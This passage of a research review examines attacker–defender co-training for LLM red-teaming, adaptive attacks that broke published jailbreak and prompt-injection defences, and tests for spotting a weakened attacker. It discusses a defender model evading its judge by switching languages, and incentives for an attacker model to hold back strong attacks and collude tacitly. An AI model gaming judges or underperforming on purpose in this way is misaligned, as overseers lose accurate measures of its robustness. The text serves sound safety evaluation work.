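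Of the factors in the training setup, the attacker's search has the most experimental support in red-teaming. Training against a stronger attacker, or one that learns, produced a more resistant defender in AdvGame, AdvGRPO and GPT-Red, but not in MAGIC. Some of that benefit may come from extra refusals, since AdvGRPO's larger attacker also made its defender more cautious.

The choice of target also affects how well an attacker learns to search. When Microsoft's researchers trained attackers alone, they used GPT-4.1 as the target. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that they had found that a relatively strong defender led to attacks that worked better on unfamiliar models.

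The evidence on reward overlap comes mainly from code generation, where removing the reward for demanding tests led to trivial tests in Code-A1 and weaker programs in ZeroCoder. In red-teaming, the KL penalty is a likely source of overlap. MAGIC sets it to zero and AdvGRPO doesn't, but they also use different judges and starting models, so comparing them can't isolate the penalty's effect. A better test would train several pairs that differ only in the attacker's KL penalty, then test each defender against attackers it didn't train with.

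AdvGame's defender was much weaker when the judge scored one answer at a time, which is good evidence that the judge matters. A faulty judge can help either the attacker or the defender. AdvGRPO's defender gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because it could otherwise evade the judge by switching languages. GPT-Red's training program rejects an attacker's jailbreak if it already contains the forbidden material and only asks the defender to translate or reword it.

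La Malfa and colleagues address shared weights and conclude that a well-posed contest requires distinct policies for the attacker and defender. Their results support this better for small models than for large ones.

Most of the evidence for using many partners in red-teaming comes from preliminary GPT-Red runs, for which OpenAI gives no figures. The pricing experiments with extra firms add little to it, because those firms all competed in one market at once, while GPT-Red's attacker faces one defender at a time.

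### What carries over from pricing

Pricing agents can use punishment strategies because they meet the same rival every period, remember the last prices and value future profit. Most red-teaming attackers, by contrast, start each episode afresh after the training program scores their previous attack. GPT-Red's training program discards the attacker's trial conversations with the defender, and neither model learns until the episode is over.

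AdvGRPO's attacker can exchange several messages with the defender and adapt to its replies. The attack reward for each message depends only on the defender's reply to that message, so a refused message earns almost no attack reward, even if it helps a later one succeed. A second reward, however, rates the attacker's messages as a series, including how they escalate.

An attacker could gain by sparing the defender if its reward counted later episodes. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard attack succeeds 50% of the time now, but training then teaches the defender to resist attacks of every kind, so that only 5% succeed from the next round on. Easy attacks succeed 20% of the time and never lead the defender to improve. With a discount factor of δ, the attacker's expected totals are:

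hard attack now: 0.50 + 0.05 · δ / (1 − δ)

easy attacks throughout: 0.20 / (1 − δ)

The attacker gets more discounted reward from easy attacks when its discount factor δ is above 2/3, and from the hard attack when δ is below 2/3. At δ = 0.95, easy attacks are worth 4.00 and the hard attack 1.45. Red-teaming that rewards each episode separately corresponds to δ = 0, where easy attacks are worth 0.20 and the hard attack 0.50. Training then favours the hard attack, even though using it reduces the attacker's reward in later rounds.

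### Incentives that reach across episodes

Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't always stop later rewards from influencing what a model learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can raise their scores by changing the data they receive later. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In co-training, an attacker likewise changes its future data whenever its attacks change the defender.

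In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. In the example above, the incentive to spare the defender is present, but rewarding each episode separately should keep it hidden.

Krueger and colleagues had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move to find out when hidden incentives are revealed. The table shows the reward for each combination of previous and current moves.

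| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The desired agent responds only to the current reward, so an agent passes the test by defecting. Simple policy-gradient agents with a discount factor of 0 almost always passed.

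Many agents failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several agents side by side. Every T steps, this method replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each agent's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. An agent that tends to cooperate probably also cooperated one step earlier, which adds 1 to its last reward, while cooperating on the last step subtracts only 0.5. Selection therefore favours cooperative agents, although no agent's own learning rule takes future rewards into account. Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more failures.

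Reinforcement learning in the outer loop can also reveal the incentive, as selection by copying does. When Krueger and colleagues used it to maximise the summed reward of the last T steps, agents again learned to cooperate, but only when T was greater than 1.

A developer could create a similar incentive by training several attacker–defender pairs and regularly copying the most successful attackers. With the numbers above, an attacker that has used only easy attacks still succeeds 20% of the time when the developer compares them, while one that has already used the hard attack succeeds only 5% of the time, so selection favours the first. Selecting pairs for low attack success is also risky, because it favours any pair whose attacker has become weak.

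Code-A1 links training rounds because its test writer's reward depends partly on how many stored tests the program passes. If a program passes 20% of a valid set of new tests, the reward is 0.80 when the program passes 40% of the stored tests, but only 0.70 when it passes none of them. Writing very hard tests now can therefore lower the test writer's reward later, which gives it an incentive to write easier ones.

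The way Wang and colleagues update the test writer should prevent this incentive from affecting its training. GRPO compares only sets of tests written for the same program, and those sets all share the same score on the stored tests. If that score falls, every set's reward drops by the same amount, so their advantages don't change. An outer loop that chose between whole test models by their average reward could still introduce the incentive.

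Longer episodes could have the same effect. In one evaluation, Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red work through ten tasks in sequence, carry lessons from one attempt to the next and choose which task to attack. If a developer trained an attacker on its total success over such a sequence while the defender was also learning, the attacker could increase that total by saving a strong attack for later.

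Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although agents in small populations with short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made readers' interests shift faster and further.

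In co-training, context swapping would rotate several attackers among several defenders. GPT-Red's pool of defenders isn't equivalent, because a single attacker keeps returning to the same defenders and can benefit from having held back against them earlier.

A language model might also have learned to consider later consequences before co-training begins. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a forum post by one of the researchers behind the prisoner's dilemma test, proposes running that test on language models. A model may just imitate familiar text, so the discussion suggests using unfamiliar material, such as an invented language. An attacker that held back because it foresaw the consequences would be colluding deliberately, not tacitly.

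### Why lock-in transfers more easily than punishment

Punishment can sustain collusion in a red-teaming pair only if strong attacks reduce the attacker's later reward and the attacker learns to avoid them for that reason. Training on strong attacks makes the defender harder to beat, which lowers the attacker's reward in later episodes, but the reward for an attack doesn't include those episodes. The defender's input is also normally limited to the current conversation, so it can't base its answers on what the attacker did in earlier episodes.

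Lock-in only requires that a learner stop trying alternatives, so it can happen without memory or foresight. A language-model attacker learns only from attacks it has written, and training often narrows the range of attacks it writes, so it can miss a better attack, just as a locked-in pricing agent misses a better price.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* suggests that the pricing agents have reached what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's expectations are correct for situations that arise in normal play but untested for all others. The same could be true of an attacker that correctly expects its usual attacks to fail but has not recently tried any other kind.

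Q-learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma provide further evidence that cooperation can last without foresight or punishment. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 and used no outer loop, yet agents in three of five runs cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The explanation is that each move tends to follow a move of the same kind:

1. A cooperating agent occasionally defects at random and earns 0.5, so defecting starts to look better and the agent switches.
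2. From the next step on, its previous move was also a defection, so defecting now earns −0.5.
3. The estimated value of defecting soon falls below that of cooperating, and the agent switches back.

The agent attributes the effect of its previous move to its current one. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Banchio and Mantegazza describe a similar mechanism in pricing. When two agents learn at the same time, their estimation errors become correlated, which can keep prices high without any punishment. GRPO should be less prone to such mistakes because it compares attacks on the same goal against the same version of the defender.

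Red-teaming differs from pricing because an attack that keeps succeeding gives the defender examples to learn from, whereas a locked-in price keeps earning a good profit. A comfortable equilibrium therefore requires something that keeps the attacker from switching to other attacks, such as a success rate so low that GRPO has no successes to compare with failures, or penalties that discourage other attacks.

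### Telling a strong defender from a weak attacker

Wang and colleagues expect their code and test models to reach an equilibrium at which further progress requires real gains in ability. A pair at a comfortable equilibrium would also stop improving, so the two equilibria can't be told apart from the training curves. Low attack success doesn't settle the question either, because it could come from a strong defender or a weak attacker.

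Testing saved versions of the attacker on a fixed model, such as the original defender, is a good first check because it takes little compute. If the final attacker does worse on that model than an earlier version did, it has lost strength during training. If it does better but rarely beats the defender it trained with, that defender has probably improved, at least against that attacker's kinds of attack.

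#### Cross-play

If attackers from other training runs succeed much more often than the defender's own attacker, the low success rate in training was specific to the pair. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have documented this problem, which they call joint policy correlation, in independently trained agents that overfit to the partners they learned with.

When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models it had not trained against, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models. This suggests that the later models were more resistant, not that the attacks were weak.

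Cross-play is less useful when every run has the same blind spot. Attackers that start from the same model and train with the same judge and penalties may all settle on the same kind of attack. Each defender would then resist every attacker from these runs, even though an outside attacker could break any of them. Attackers from a different developer, or at least trained with a different method, provide a stronger test.

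#### A fresh attacker against the frozen defender

A developer can also freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it. This corresponds to the dynamic-programming test of the pricing agents, which was exact because the pricing game had only 225 states. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models because there are so many possible texts. The new attacker's success therefore gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker could do.

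Testing agents against an opponent that plays its best reply provides information that tests with training partners can't. Luo and colleagues found that pricing agents trained with UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose value is still uncertain, colluded well with their training partners, but a best-reply opponent could often exploit them.

Training two fresh attackers can help identify the cause of a weakness. The first keeps all the original reward terms, including the KL penalty. The second earns reward only for valid attacks that succeed.

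| With the original rewards | With rewards only for success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much more successful than the old attacker | Much more successful | The old attacker had stopped searching effectively |
| No more successful | Much more successful | The extra reward terms discouraged stronger attacks |
| No more successful | No more successful | The defender is strong, or both new attackers searched poorly |

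In the two-by-two example, where hard attacks carry a penalty of 0.25, the first fresh attacker would still choose easy attacks and succeed 10% of the time. The second would switch to hard attacks and succeed 30% of the time. A developer can restart or diversify the search if the old attacker had stalled, but has to change the rewards if they discourage stronger attacks.

A fresh attacker can fail for the same reasons as the original one, for example because it collapses onto one approach or succeeds too rarely to learn. Training an attacker the same way against the original, undefended model provides a baseline. If that attacker also fails, the fresh attacker's failure against the trained defender is little evidence that the defender is robust.

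#### A larger search budget

In training, an attacker may get only one attempt per goal against a defender that outsiders can attack thousands of times. GCG, which uses the defender's gradients, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of 20 tokens. But success rises with the number of attempts even if the attacker tries nothing new, so a higher success rate with a larger budget doesn't by itself show that the attacker has stalled.

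A simple bound helps here. If an attacker succeeds in a share p of single attempts on average, then n independent attempts at each goal will succeed at least once on at most this share of goals:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trained attacker succeeds on 2% of its attempts, 20 independent attempts per goal can be expected to succeed on at most 33% of goals. The share reaches 33% only when every goal is equally difficult. If some goals are harder than others, it is lower, because extra attempts are wasted on goals that were already easy or are nearly impossible. If an adaptive search with 20 attempts succeeds on 60% of goals, repetition alone can't explain the difference, and the search must be finding attacks that the trained attacker rarely writes.

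If an attacker's success rate levels off as it uses more computation, the cause may be the attacker's limits rather than the defender's strength. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, with three runs for each attacker. Both progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks as it used more computation.

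#### Human attackers and a different judge

Human attackers have different habits from a trained model, and no KL penalty keeps them close to its original style. They are most useful when they know how the defence works and can see how it responds to their attempts. Old human-written attacks are a weaker test because their writers could not adapt them to the new defender.

These tests also need a different judge from the one used in training. If the training judge misses some kind of harmful answer, cross-play, fresh attackers and larger budgets will miss it too when the same judge scores them. Human reviewers should check at least a sample of the results, including attacks that were scored as failures.

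### Adaptive attacks on published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied tests of this kind to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had typically tested such defences on fixed collections of old attacks or with general-purpose attack methods that used little computation. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and assumed an attacker with ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defence could be broken, regardless of how much computation that took.

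"The Attacker Moves Second" used four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming. The reinforcement-learning attack resembles the fresh-attacker test, since a language model proposes attacks and is trained on their scores with GRPO. The search attack uses a language model to alter promising attempts over many rounds. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

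The table groups the defences by type and gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | 3 | above 95% |
| Training on example attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate detector | 4 | above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks | 2 | up to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The original evaluations found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For one defence trained on example attacks, the reported rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting faults in the scoring.

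Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against it, so the rates don't rank the defences. But the study does show that a defence can have serious weaknesses despite a very low reported attack success rate if it was tested against weak attacks.

These results don't show that any of the defences had reached a comfortable equilibrium. Only three were trained on attacks, and those attacks came from programs that used fixed rules and optimisation methods, not from an attacker model that learned alongside the defence. One of the hidden-check defences came closest to co-training. Its developers trained a detector with a minimax objective, which aims for the best result against the strongest attack, and reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the adaptive attack got past it every time.

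Nasr and colleagues compare their results with the history of image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks also failed to protect against adaptive ones. Only optimising the attacks inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it covered. This supports co-training over training on a fixed collection of attacks, as long as the attacker keeps producing varied attacks.

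On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. The human result therefore doesn't measure how well a typical participant did. The researchers concluded that automated attacks couldn't yet replace human ones.

More recent automated attackers have narrowed that gap or reversed it in some settings. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red substantially outperformed human red-teamers on scenarios from a prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Without access to the defender, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans, and it did better when it could test its attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed. Human testers may therefore be most valuable for finding kinds of attack that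 were missing from training.

Nasr and colleagues also warn developers not to treat the attacks in their study as a target. Once a defender has trained against a particular test, a good score on it no longer shows how the defender will handle different attacks. Even withstanding every available attack doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because an untried attack might still break it.
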